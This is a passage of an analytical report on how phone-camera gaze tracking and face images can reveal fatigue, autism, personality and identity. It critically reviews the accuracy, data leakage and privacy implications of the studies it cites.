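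In other settings, gaze and context do seem to work better together. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a reading system that combined the wearer's gaze with the text in front of them. On recordings that 25 people had annotated themselves, it did better than systems that used either one alone. *Camera-based implicit mind reading by capturing higher-order semantic dynamics of human gaze* (2025) combined gaze with an analysis of the scene and recognised emotions with an average score of about 73% when people watched 360-degree videos. However, it used eight cameras, a very different setup from a phone.

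Repeated measurement helps with random error. Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children*, report how consistent some camera measurements are. Ninety-four children took the same tablet test at least twice, typically a week apart. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the share of time spent looking at people had a reliability of 0.43, and blink rate was between 0.50 and 0.67. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* sessions when one session has reliability *r*:

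reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between single sessions is *r* = 0.43, averaging four sessions gives a reliability of about 0.75. An app that people open every day could therefore turn a rather noisy measurement into a fairly stable one within a week.

An app can record the same pupil response many times and still misread its cause. Suppose someone only reads messages from a former partner in bed with the lights off. Their pupils will be wide every time because of the dark, but if the app's maker attributes this to the messages, a hundred recordings will only strengthen the maker's confidence in the wrong explanation. To rule out the darkness, the app would have to show similar messages at other times of day, which amounts to running an experiment on the user.

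So the reply applies better to a company that controls what people see and can watch them for months than to one with a few minutes of recordings. But the evidence so far suggests that emotions are recognised mostly from context, and that ordinary gaze adds little. Some laws restrict emotion recognition, but people also have reason to worry about software that gets their emotions wrong.

### Tiredness, attention and reading difficulty

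The evidence on tiredness is more direct because it comes from a phone. *Digital biomarker of mental fatigue* (Tseng, Valliappan and colleagues, 2021) used Google's phone tracker to track people's eyes during about an hour of dull tasks. In the first experiment, 17 people watched an object move in a circle and tapped the screen whenever it took on a particular shape. In the second, 15 people proofread English passages. After each block of work, participants answered a short questionnaire about how tired they felt.

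In the circle task, average tiredness rose from 0.5 to 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Task accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 97.4%, but participants' gaze strayed about 40% further from the object. From 75 seconds of gaze data, a model could correctly tell 80% of the time whether someone was tired, with an AUC of 0.82. Using 150 seconds raised the AUC to 0.84.

The 80% comes from an unseen-person test and is well above the 60% or so that always guessing "tired" would have scored. But the model also needed earlier recordings of the new person, because it expressed each measurement relative to that person's own average:

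adjusted value = (measurement − personal average) ÷ personal average

It therefore could not have assessed a stranger from their first 75 seconds. This limit offers little protection to an app's regular users, because the app could easily collect their personal averages.

The proofreading result is probably more important for privacy, because people often read on their phones but rarely follow a circling object. In the proofreading task, a model that used reading speed and the length of fixations and saccades had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for a model that used only how well people spotted errors. An app could apply the gaze-based model to someone reading the news.

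Both experiments took place in a laboratory with small groups, and the recordings of tired participants came mostly from late in the session. People shift in their seats over an hour, which can spoil the calibration and would also make gaze look less accurate. This matters less for proofreading, where the model did not use the distance from a target. Tseng and colleagues say field trials are needed and should cover other causes of tiredness, such as lack of sleep and stress.

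*Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* reviews studies using dedicated eye trackers in which tired people blinked longer and more often, made smaller saccades and had smaller pupils. Classifiers in three of the studies it covers were 87% to 92% accurate. Blinks are the easiest of these signals for a phone to detect. Tseng and colleagues mention earlier phone systems that monitored drivers and workers for blinks, head turns and yawns, but the studies of those systems did not check the results against validated measures of fatigue.

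It is easier to detect whether someone is looking at a phone than whether they are thinking about what is on it, because people can stare at a page for a minute and take in nothing. *Disease Prediction Using Machine Learning on Smartphone-Based Eye, Skin, and Voice Data* describes a tool called OWLET that could track even babies' gaze remotely, and was used to measure the attention span of 127 infants while a caregiver was with them.

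In Google's 2020 study, 17 people read exam-style passages on a phone and answered questions about them. Valliappan and colleagues rated the difficulty of ten factual questions by how many people got each one wrong. When a question was harder, readers spent a smaller share of their looking time on the part of the passage that held the answer. The correlation was −0.72, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The time people took to answer had no statistically significant correlation with difficulty (0.18), so gaze provided information about difficulty that answer time did not.

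Each of the ten data points, though, is a question averaged over readers. They show that a phone can help exam writers find difficult questions, but not that it can identify a poor reader, let alone diagnose dyslexia. The software also needed the location of the answer, which a homework app would have but most apps would not.

### Autism

Cameras on phones and tablets have produced their most impressive results in health screening, especially for autism. Autistic children tend to look less at people and faces than other children do. Doctors want to detect autism early so that children get help sooner, but many families wait a long time for a specialist.

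In *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (2023), Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues tested an app called SenseToKnow on 475 toddlers aged 17 to 36 months during routine visits to four clinics. Each child sat on a parent's lap about 60 cm from an iPad on a tripod. The app played short films, some with a person on one side of the screen and a toy on the other, while the front camera recorded the child. An examiner standing behind the child called their name three times. The child then popped bubbles on the screen. The test took about ten minutes.

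Forty-nine of the children later received an autism diagnosis, and the psychologists who did the assessments did not know the app's results. The app took 23 measurements, 19 from the camera and four from the bubble game. The table shows how well different groups of measurements separated autistic children from children with typical development. Sensitivity is the share of autistic children the test flagged, and specificity is the share of the other children it cleared.

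| Measurements | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 0.90 | 88% | 81% |
| Head movements | 0.86 | 88% | 74% |
| Facing the screen | 0.84 | 88% | 66% |
| Gaze | 0.78 | 63% | 85% |
| Movements of the brows and mouth | 0.76 | 63% | 83% |
| Response to name | 0.66 | 84% | 47% |
| Bubble game | 0.58 | 80% | 39% |

Head movements alone did better than gaze alone at detecting autism. Perochon and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking test of 1,863 young children that correctly ruled out autism in 98% of those without it but detected only 17% of those with it. A company that deleted the video and kept only gaze data would therefore have much weaker evidence of autism, which makes this one of the clearest cases where deleting the images would protect people.

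The app flagged 106 children in this comparison, of whom 43 (40.6%) were autistic. Perochon and colleagues compare this with 14.6% for the questionnaire that American clinics normally use, a figure from a study of more than 25,000 children. This makes the app look better than it should, because autism was much more common in their trial than in the population. When they adjusted for a population in which about 2% of children are autistic, the app's figure fell to 8.8%. The app's real advantage is that it found 88% of the autistic children, while the questionnaire found 39% in the larger study.

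The app's error rate also differed by race. Among children with typical development, it wrongly flagged 17% of the white children and 46% of the Black children. The second figure is imprecise because it is based on only 28 children, 13 of whom were flagged, but the gap is too large to ignore. Perochon and colleagues report the lower specificity for Black children and call for larger studies, although they also write that the app performed similarly across races.

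Princeton Engineering's *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (August 2026) reported that SenseToKnow identifies autism in children who also have attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In the study behind this report, Aikat and colleagues tested 183 children aged three to eight who had autism, ADHD, both or neither, using the same mix of gaze, head, face, blink, name and touch measurements. After correction for multiple comparisons, autism was linked to 21 of the 23 measurements, and ADHD to none. No measurement differed between autistic children with ADHD and those without it.

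This answers a real doubt about the app, that it might simply detect any child who develops differently. But the study compares group averages, and groups with different averages can still overlap a great deal, so "distinguishes" is a rather strong word. The camera also picked up very little of a disorder that is defined partly by trouble paying attention.

*Smartphones screen children for autism using eye tracking* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes a preprint on WISE-Screen, a tool that used an ordinary phone to track the gaze of 16 autistic children and 19 others while they looked at pictures and did short tasks. Its AUC was 0.91, but a model that used only basic demographic facts reached 0.82, which suggests that the two groups were poorly matched. Adjusting for age and sex lowered the tool's AUC to 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.92. A sample of 35 children aged between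 2½ and 17 is too small to show whether the true value is close to guessing or very good.

Phones can at least make the kind of measurement such tests need. Strobl, Lipsmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Look me in the eye*, asked 17 healthy adults to look at either the eyes or the mouth of a face on a phone, because autistic people tend to spend less time looking at the eyes. Without calibration, the software chose the wrong feature in 33% of frames. A simple calibration reduced this to 18%, or to 5% when the face on the screen was larger. These are best-case figures, because the phone had to be within about 20 cm of the user's face, closer than most people hold it, and the software could not find the face and eyes in a quarter of the frames.

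Results from home recordings are mixed. *Neurobehavioral assessment of sensorimotor function in autism* (2026) found that autistic children turned away from the phone more, moved their heads more and gave more sideways glances. Its preprint reports that 536 children enrolled and that the phones recorded them at home. *Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos* (Rasool and Washington, 2026) tested software that recognises facial emotions on 100 home videos from an app, half of them of autistic children. Used alone, the software gave an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. The AUC rose to 0.76 when people replaced the software's uncertain readings, which meant labelling about 60% of the frames.

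### Memory problems and other conditions

Mild cognitive impairment is a decline in memory or thinking that goes beyond normal ageing and often comes before dementia. Wolf, Tripanpitak and colleagues (2023), in *Eye-tracking paradigms for the assessment of mild cognitive impairment*, reviewed 18 studies and found that people with the condition move their eyes differently. In one type of test, people see a familiar picture beside a new one. Those with the impairment pay less attention to the new picture than other people do.

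A calibrated phone could probably run that test, since it only has to distinguish the left side of the screen from the right. A photo app already shows people old and new pictures together. But Wolf and colleagues treat phone cameras as a future possibility and call for long-term studies in laboratories and realistic settings. Valliappan and colleagues suggest using phones to screen for concussion, which affects how well people follow a moving object. When they tested people on this kind of tracking, the phone followed their eyes with an error of 0.39 cm, but the test did not compare people with and without concussion.

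Some illnesses are visible in the eye itself. *Disease Prediction Using Machine Learning on Smartphone-Based Eye, Skin, and Voice Data* describes a program that detected cataracts in phone photographs with 96.6% accuracy, in a sample of 100 people, half of whom had one. Gaze data would not reveal a cataract, although stored eye images might if they were sharp enough.

### From a clinic to everyone's phone

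Suppose a test for some condition has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 80%, and 3% of people have the condition. An app runs it on 10,000 users. Of the 300 who have the condition, the test flags 240. Of the 9,700 who don't, it wrongly flags 20%, or 1,940. That makes 2,180 flagged people, of whom only 11% have the condition. In general:

share of flagged people who have it = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

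A positive result from the same test is much more likely to be correct in a specialist clinic. If 30% of the children referred there have the condition, 63% of those the test flags will have it.

Clinics can also cope with false alarms, because a flag leads to a proper assessment. *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism* notes that most home screening apps give a probability that helps decide who should see a specialist first. A false alarm then means some worry and an appointment for the family. When an app tests people secretly, nobody follows up, and the label stays in a profile that they don't know about and can't correct.

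Flagging only people who fail the test twice would raise the 11% to 33% if the errors on the two tests were independent. The gain is likely to be smaller, because a toddler who fidgets for reasons unrelated to autism will probably fidget next week too.

Secret testing would probably also lower the sensitivity and specificity. SenseToKnow's figures come from toddlers who sat on a parent's lap and watched specially made films on a tablet that stayed still. An app used secretly would record adults on buses and children watching cartoons in odd positions on a sofa. It would also test people with conditions that the original study didn't include, some of whom would resemble the people it was meant to find.

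A company might find the results useful despite their poor accuracy. Someone in the flagged group is nearly four times as likely to have the condition as a random user, so an advertiser selling a treatment might gladly pay to reach that group. An insurer or employer might think it worthwhile to turn away the whole group as a precaution, even though 89% of the people in it are healthy.

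## Does gaze reveal personality?

Personality changes slowly, so a company that worked out a user's personality once could use the result for years. Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness (curious and creative), conscientiousness (self-disciplined and organised), extraversion (sociable and assertive), agreeableness (friendly and cooperative) and neuroticism (prone to anxiety and low moods).

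Experiments give some reason to expect these traits to affect gaze. *Eye Movements During Everyday Behavior Predict Personality Traits* (Hoppe, Loetscher and colleagues, 2018) cites one in which optimists spent less time than pessimists looking at unpleasant pictures, such as photographs of skin cancer. In another, people high in openness fixated for longer on abstract animations. But these are average differences between groups, and a company that profiles people needs to judge each person accurately.

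### How the experiments work

Nearly all the experiments use the same method. Participants fill in a questionnaire that scores them on each trait. The researchers then divide the scores for each trait into low, medium and high groups, usually with about a third of the participants in each. An eye tracker records the participants while they do something, and software extracts measurements called features from the recording, such as how often they blink and how long their fixations last. Finally, a classifier learns which features go with which group and predicts which group new people belong to. Random guessing would give a macro F1, the score that counts every group equally, of about 0.33.

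The dividing lines between personality groups are rather arbitrary. Two people whose scores differ by one point can get different labels, and in a small sample even people with identical scores can. *Detecting Personality Traits Using Eye-Tracking Data* (Berkovsky, Taib and colleagues, 2019) had only 21 participants, and some people who scored 12 for extraversion were placed in the low group and others in the medium group. No classifier could reliably separate those people, so a nearly perfect result should make readers suspicious. The questionnaires also record how people describe themselves, which may differ from how they behave.

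### A campus errand

Hoppe's team gave 50 students and staff at an Australian university five dollars each and asked them to walk to a campus shop, buy something and come back. A head-mounted tracker recorded their eyes 60 times a second for about 12 minutes, and 42 of the recordings were good enough to analyse. The software calculated 207 features, including simple averages and counts of short sequences of eye movements, such as a long jump up followed by a short one. The team trained a separate classifier for each trait and tested it only on people left out of its training data.

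Macro F1 was 0.49 for extraversion, 0.46 for agreeableness, 0.43 for conscientiousness, 0.40 for neuroticism and 0.31 for openness. Hoppe and colleagues conclude that eye movements reliably predict all of these traits except openness, but not yet accurately enough for practical use.

"Reliably" is too strong for a sample of this size. The typical error in an accuracy figure that comes from guessing is:

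standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With *p* = 1/3 and *n* = 42 people, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a program that guesses at random will usually get between 19% and 48% right. Macro F1 is close to accuracy when the groups are equal in size, so only the extraversion score is clearly outside this range. The paper's confidence intervals are much narrower, but they come from repeating the analysis 100 times on the same 42 people with different random starting points, so they don't show how much the scores would change with another 42 people. Predictions for one of the two curiosity questionnaires scored 0.27, almost as far below chance as the neuroticism score was above it.

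The team also split each recording in half and compared the predictions from the two halves. The correlation was 0.83 for extraversion, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0.64 for openness, even though the openness predictions were no better than guessing. People evidently move their eyes in a consistent way, so a classifier will give consistent answers about them whether or not those answers are right.

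Longer tracking may therefore not help a company much, because a lasting eye-movement habit can make the classifier wrong every time. A change of activity makes more difference. The correlation for extraversion fell to 0.61 between predictions from inside the shop and predictions from the walk.

### Twenty seconds of Facebook

In *Twenty seconds of visual behaviour on social media gives insight into personality*, Woods, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment much closer to what a social media company might do. They analysed data from 180 students who scrolled through their own Facebook feeds on a desktop monitor while an infrared tracker recorded their eyes 300 times a second. The classifiers used only the first 20 seconds, in which people typically viewed two to four posts.

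The groups were not quite equal in size. For extraversion, 59 people were low, 48 medium and 73 high. A program that ignored gaze data and labeled everyone highly extraverted would classify 73 of the 180 people correctly (40.6%). The best classifier got 89 people right (49.4%), which is 16 more, and misclassified the other 91. The table gives the same comparison for all five traits.

| Trait | Correct with the best classifier | Correct by always guessing the largest group | Difference |
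|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 89 | 73 | 16 |
| Conscientiousness | 77 | 65 | 12 |
| Openness | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| Neuroticism | 64 | 63 | 1 |
| Agreeableness | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The same extraversion result looks better when measured by macro F1. The classifier scored 0.476, while always guessing the largest group scored 0.19 because it gets no credit for the other two groups. Both comparisons are valid, but the number of people classified correctly is easier to interpret.

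The result for extraversion is unlikely to be luck. The researchers shuffled the trait labels many times to see how often a classifier would do as well by chance, and the probability was below 0.1% even after they corrected for having tried several models. The result for conscientiousness is less convincing. A classifier given only the kinds of content on the page classified 72 people correctly, just five fewer than the one with gaze data. Woods and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the openness result, because the classifier almost never recognised people in the medium group.

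The extraversion classifier used 15 general measurements, including the number of fixations and the length of saccades, and did not need data about what was on the screen. Woods and colleagues suggest that software of this kind could assess personality while preserving privacy, since it need not process the feed. The software would still profile the person reading the feed, even though the posts would stay private.

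It's unclear how well these measurements would work on a phone. Several are based on how long saccades last, which phones measure poorly. Another is how fast the person moves down the page, which any app can measure without a camera.

### When the model has already met the people

The highest recent scores for predicting the Big Five traits come from a study that used a tablet. In *Characterizing Personality from Eye-Tracking*, He, McKay and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to explore a museum's iPad app and choose their five favourite objects. An infrared tracker mounted above the screen, not the iPad's own camera, recorded gaze position and pupil size. A neural network then predicted each trait from 1.67-second clips.

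In the main test, macro F1 was between 0.73 and 0.78, far above anything in the Facebook experiment. The researchers describe their method as free of leakage, meaning that no information from the test data enters training. No clip appeared in both the training and test sets, but the researchers split each person's recording between them, so the network was trained and tested on different clips of the same people.

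Suppose one participant has unusually wide pupils, sits a little to the left and scored high on openness. The network can learn that wide pupils and a leftward gaze mean high openness. It will then be right about new clips of this participant, but what it learned won't apply to strangers. If each participant had been assigned a random colour instead of an openness score, the network could have learned to predict the colour in the same way.

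The data from the iPad experiment made it easy to tell participants apart. The team rescaled pupil size using the average for everyone in the training data, which leaves the differences between people in place. A much simpler model, using only basic statistics such as the average and range of gaze position and pupil size, scored 0.65 to 0.70 in the same test. Average pupil size over less than two seconds could easily help to distinguish 25 people, but it is hard to believe that it reveals so much about conscientiousness.

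*On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), a paper about drones that recognise distress signals, calls this problem subject leakage. It cites a review in which Kapoor and Narayanan found some form of leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines. Shen and colleagues, who built the emotion-reading glasses, warn that randomly dividing up recordings often inflates accuracy in research on bodily signals.

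He and colleagues also tested the network on people left out of its training data. They divided the 25 people into five groups and tested the network on each group after training it on the other four.

| Trait | Macro F1, same people | Macro F1, unseen people | Spread between folds (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Openness | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Extraversion | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
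| Conscientiousness | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Agreeableness | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

The scores fell by 0.03 to 0.11 for every trait, but their spread matters more. Each fold contains thousands of clips from only five people, and all of a person's clips carry the same label, so the fold provides closer to five pieces of evidence than thousands. Classifying one more person correctly or incorrectly changes the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points. Random guessing gets at least three of the five people right about one time in five. For conscientiousness, a rough 95% interval around the average runs from 0.35 to 0.97, so the true score could be anywhere from slightly better than guessing to nearly perfect.

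Luck is still a poor explanation for the whole table. Guessing would classify 15 or more of the 25 people correctly less than 1% of the time, and the network did about that well on all five traits. The signal may have been unusually strong because everyone used the same app for the same task. The way the team trained the network could also explain the results. They stopped training once the score on validation data no longer improved, and they don't mention a separate set of people for validation. If they used the test people, they stopped when the network happened to suit those people best, which would raise the scores.

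He and colleagues explain that they couldn't test on one person at a time because a single person belongs to only one group, which makes macro F1 meaningless. They could have collected all 25 predictions and then calculated one score. This would have shown readers how many of the 25 people the network classified correctly, which is the number they most need.

The study's main new idea is that gaps in the recording are informative, since people look away when they think. Adding information about the gaps raised scores in the same-people test from 0.66–0.72 to 0.73–0.78. This would matter for phones, whose gaze data are full of gaps. But a tracker also loses some people's eyes more often than others', so gaps may help a network to recognise people. And on a phone, many gaps occur only because the user is holding it at an odd angle.

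### High scores with fixed pictures

Some laboratory experiments report even higher scores. Berkovsky's team showed 21 people 50 emotional photographs and seven film clips, which took about 23 minutes, and tracked their eyes with infrared glasses. The researchers predicted 16 traits, including extraversion, narcissism and a liking for fun. They trained each classifier on 20 people and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for everyone. The best type of classifier was right 86% of the time on average, and for extraversion it was right about 17 of the 21 people.

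Woods and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation for the gap between these figures and their own. Berkovsky's participants all saw the same pictures in the same order, so differences in their gaze had to come from the participants themselves. In the Facebook experiment, each participant saw different posts, so someone who looked longer at text may simply have had more text to read.

If this explanation were complete, it would be bad for privacy. A company that shows the same popular video to millions of users has something close to a laboratory stimulus, and it can compare each viewer with all the others.

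But the method may be flawed. The team started with 120 measurements per person and used a program to select the three to ten most strongly linked to each trait. Even if none of the 120 had anything to do with personality, about six would be linked to any given trait by chance at the usual 5% significance level. If the program selects measurements using data from all 21 people, the test person's data affects the selection. A chance link will then seem to hold for that person too, even though the classifier was not trained on their data.

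To avoid this, researchers have to repeat the selection for every test person without using that person's data. Berkovsky and colleagues don't say that they did. *Personality Sensing* (Taib, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper on the same experiment, adds skin conductance measurements and describes the selection in more detail. For each trait, it gives only one size for the set of selected measurements. Repeating the selection 21 times would normally have produced sets of different sizes, so the team probably selected the measurements once, using everyone's data. This is an inference from how they report the work, but it is enough reason not to rely on the 86%.

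The results also depended heavily on the choice of classifier. On the same data, one standard type averaged 35%, hardly better than guessing. The study's conclusions are based mainly on the best of the seven classifiers tried.

Selecting measurements also had a large effect in *Detecting five-pattern personality traits using eye movement features for observing emotional faces* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which studied personality types from traditional Chinese medicine in 51 people. The classifiers did significantly better after a program cut down the original list of 260 measurements, and the best classifier for each trait was more than 70% accurate. Discarding useless measurements can produce a real improvement, but a leak of test data into the selection can also raise the score, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

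### Has anyone repeated the results?

Two studies have applied the errand experiment's measurements to new situations. *AI can see you* (Tsigeman, Zemliak and colleagues, 2024) studied Russian teenagers who wore tracking glasses while they walked to an interactive museum, explored it for ten minutes and walked back. It analysed 30 of them, testing eight types of classifier on eight traits (the Big Five plus three darker ones such as narcissism) separately for the walk, the museum and the whole recording.

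Of the 192 tests, 45 beat chance. The highest score, 0.48, was for neuroticism using the recordings of the walk, but no classifier could predict neuroticism from the museum recordings. The random forest, which Hoppe's team had used, tied for worst of the eight classifiers. Tsigeman and colleagues suggest that traits only show in situations that bring them out. That may be true, but it could explain almost any pattern of successes and failures, and with 192 tests, some will succeed by chance.

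*Personality traits prediction based on eye movements while reading manga* (Wada, 2025) presents its study as a conceptual replication, a test of the same idea in a different setting. Fifty-one Japanese students spent about a minute and a half reading a 13-page comic in front of an infrared tracker. Wada used a slightly modified version of the errand study's software and kept each person's data in either the training set or the test set. Prediction of extraversion scored 0.49, and none of the classifiers beat chance on the other four traits.

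The table puts the unseen-person scores side by side, using the best classifier for each trait where a study tried several.

| Trait | Hoppe and colleagues, 42 people | Woods and colleagues, 180 people | Wada, 51 people | He and colleagues, 25 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Agreeableness | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
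| Neuroticism | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Extraversion stands out because its scores were so consistent. Wada points out that its score in the museum study was also similar, at 0.46, so researchers on three continents got nearly the same result from people who were shopping, scrolling, reading and walking around a museum. There is also some agreement about the cause. Extraverts made more fixations per second both in Wada's study and in an earlier experiment with abstract animations. SR Research's *The Way we Look at an Image or a Webpage* describes a further study of 91 people, in which links between gaze and personality held across viewing tasks, though SR Research makes eye trackers and has an interest in the result.

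There are also reasons for doubt. Three of the four studies with similar scores used essentially the same set of measurements, so they may share any bias it introduces. With 30 to 50 participants, scores should differ by several points between studies even if the true accuracy is identical, so the close match is partly luck. The museum score was the best of 24 attempts. The most informative measurements also differed between studies. Sequences of saccades were among the most informative in the errand study, but in Wada's study the features describing sequences were no better than guessing. Chen, Cai and colleagues tracked people on a shopping website and sorted them into high and low groups. According to Wada, extraversion was the only trait they could not predict with more than 70% accuracy.

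Gaze probably carries a weak signal about extraversion. The Facebook experiment is the best evidence because it had by far the most participants and the most careful check against chance results. For the other four traits, the results conflict too much to establish a link with gaze. The scores above 0.6 need to be replicated with a few hundred people before anyone relies on them.

No one seems to have directly replicated any of these studies, using the same task and equipment with new people. Hoppe's and Woods's teams have published their code, which already covers much of the work of repeating their studies.

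There also seems to be no published study that predicts personality using only a phone's camera. The iPad experiment comes closest, but it used a separate infrared tracker. A phone could measure some of what these classifiers use. In Wada's study, the three most informative measurements for extraversion were vertical and horizontal variation in gaze and blink rate. If the first two reflect how widely people looked around the page, as Wada believes, a phone could estimate them roughly, and it could count blinks from the eye images. It could not measure pupil size, which was important for predicting neuroticism on the campus errand. Until somebody tests this, it is reasonable to assume that a phone would predict personality somewhat less accurately than the infrared trackers.

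### What a weak prediction is worth

A prediction that is wrong about half the time can still be worth money to a company that makes it millions of times. Woods and colleagues cite research in which advertisements matched to people's personality led to up to 50% more purchases than advertisements that were not. Suppose a company has 10 million users and three versions of an advertisement, one for each level of extraversion. Suppose also that 1% of people buy after seeing the wrong version and 1.5% after seeing the right one. Then:

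extra purchases = users × increase in the share who see the right version × difference in purchase rate

Without profiling, the company shows everyone the version for the largest group, which suits 40.6% of them. With predictions as good as those in the Facebook experiment, 49.4% see the right version, and the company puts about five million people in the wrong group. The increase of 8.8 percentage points brings 4,400 more purchases (10,000,000 × 0.088 × 0.005) on top of roughly 120,000, an improvement of a little under 4%. This is close to a best case because it uses the highest figure for the effect of matching.

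Companies can also predict personality without a camera. *Personality Trait Inference Via Mobile Phone Sensors* (2024) predicts the Big Five from other smartphone data, and many studies have used Facebook activity. Woods and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 datasets in which the average correlation between people's online traces and their Big Five scores was 0.34. If both follow a bell curve, predictions with that correlation would place about 43% of people in the correct third of scores for a trait, compared with 33% for guessing.

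The 43% is lower than the 49% for gaze and extraversion, but the comparison favors gaze because the 43% is an average over many datasets and all five traits, while the 49% is for the best trait in a single experiment. As with interests, gaze would probably add the most for new users, because it requires only 20 seconds of scrolling and no history. Woods and colleagues suggest combining the two sources, but nobody seems to have measured how much this would improve predictions.

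Mistakes about personality matter little to an advertiser, because someone who sees the wrong version of an advertisement usually ignores it. Berkovsky and colleagues suggest that eye tracking could help with recruitment, where applicants have a reason to give false answers to a questionnaire and can't consciously control their pupils. With the accuracy of the Facebook experiment, an employer who wanted extraverts would misjudge about half the applicants, and those applicants would have no questionnaire answers to cite if they disputed the result.

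## What do face and eye images reveal, and can they identify a person?

A gaze estimator reduces a picture of a face or eyes to a position on the screen and discards nearly everything else. Anyone who keeps the picture can compute the position again later, but nobody can rebuild the face from the position alone. The picture therefore reveals everything the gaze data do, plus a good deal unrelated to where the person was looking.

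### Recognising a face

Face recognition starts with the same pre-processing as gaze estimation, but its neural network outputs a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network so that two photographs of the same person give similar templates and photographs of different people do not. The software compares two templates to confirm that a phone's owner is holding it, and compares a stranger's template with every template in a database to find out who the stranger is.

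Face recognition works very well with good photographs. In 2019, NIST, the American standards agency that runs the best-known independent tests, reported that when the top algorithms searched portraits of 12 million people, they failed to rank the right person first only about 0.1% of the time. Ageing, facial injuries and poor pictures caused most of these errors.

That measure covers only people who are in the database. A stricter test also includes searches for people who aren't, and allows a system to wrongly name somebody in only one in a thousand of those searches. NEC's software missed 0.15% of people on this test, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Accuracy is still improving. Idemia said in August 2026 that it had cut its errors on visa photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry (ID Tech Wire, *IDEMIA reports top placements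 in latest NIST face recognition tests*, 2026).

Front-camera photos are worse than passport photos because people hold their phones low, turn away and sit in the dark. In the 2018 field study by Khamis's team, only 29% of the photos showed a whole face. But an app that films its user for weeks needs only a few good frames to recognize them. Even without a database of names, the makers of two apps can work out that an account on each belongs to the same person if the face templates computed for those accounts are similar.

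In 2019, NIST found that many face recognition algorithms wrongly matched two different Asian or African American people 10 to 100 times as often as two different white people. Some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps, and all the systems tested are now old. If a company uses face recognition to link a person's accounts, a false match could add a stranger's history to that person's profile.

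Software can also estimate age, sex and ethnic background from a face. In NIST's 2024 tests of age estimation, the best algorithm was off by 3.1 years on average for visa photographs, and errors were usually larger for women. Cropping the picture to the eyes leaves some of this information, because the crop still shows eye and skin colour, the shape of the eyelids and the wrinkles around the eyes, which researchers have used to estimate age.

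Deleting a face image doesn't remove all the privacy risk if the template is kept. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which face templates alone still revealed demographic details, even though the networks had been trained only to tell people apart.

### Recognising an iris

The iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, has a fine texture that forms in early childhood and stays the same for life. India's national identity system and some border controls use it to identify people. *An Open-Source Framework for Quality-Assured Smartphone-Based Visible Light Iris Recognition* (Venkataswamy, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual four-step method of iris recognition.

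1. Segmentation finds the inner and outer edges of the iris and masks out eyelids, lashes and bright reflections. The standard that sets quality rules for these images, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 6* (2015), requires at least 70% of the ring to be visible.
2. Normalisation unrolls the ring into a rectangular strip, 512 by 64 pixels in this system, so that the size of the pupil and the distance to the camera no longer matter.
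3. Encoding runs filters along the strip to measure its pattern of light and dark, and stores the results as a string of ones and zeros, the iris code.
4. Matching compares two codes bit by bit:

distance = bits that differ ÷ bits visible in both images

Codes from unrelated eyes agree on about half their bits by chance, so their distance is close to 0.5. Codes from two pictures of the same eye have a much smaller distance. The software repeats the comparison with one code shifted slightly left or right, in case the person tilted their head, and keeps the lowest distance.

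All of this requires a picture in which the texture is visible. The number of pixels across the iris depends on the camera and the distance:

pixels across the iris = frame width in pixels × iris width ÷ (2 × distance × tan(half the angle of view))

An iris is about 11.7 mm wide. At 30 cm, a camera with an 80-degree field of view captures an area about 503 mm wide (2 × 300 × tan 40°), so the iris spans 2.3% of the image's width. That is 93 pixels in an image 4,000 pixels wide and 15 pixels in one 640 pixels wide.

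MOSIP is an open-source platform on which governments build identity systems. Its *Biometric Image Specification* requires an iris to be at least 150 pixels wide to check someone's identity and 210 to register them. Neurotechnology's *Technical Specifications* set a smaller minimum for the company's commercial iris software, a radius of 64 pixels, or a width of 128.

| Frame width | Distance | Pixels across the iris | Neurotechnology's minimum (128) | MOSIP's minimum for a check (150) |
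|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 pixels | 30 cm | 15 | Far below | Far below |
| 4,000 pixels | 30 cm | 93 | Below | Below |
| 4,000 pixels | 20 cm | 139 | Above | Below |
| 8,000 pixels | 30 cm | 186 | Above | Above |

The last row is roughly what a 50-megapixel front camera could deliver. Lee, Choi and colleagues note in *EyeQ* (2026) that some Android phones already have one. Even with enough pixels, a picture may be too blurred or badly lit to use.

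An app that saves only small frames would therefore protect its users' irises quite well but do little to protect their faces. A face 15 cm wide still spans about 190 pixels in the 640-pixel frame, more than many face-recognition networks take as input.

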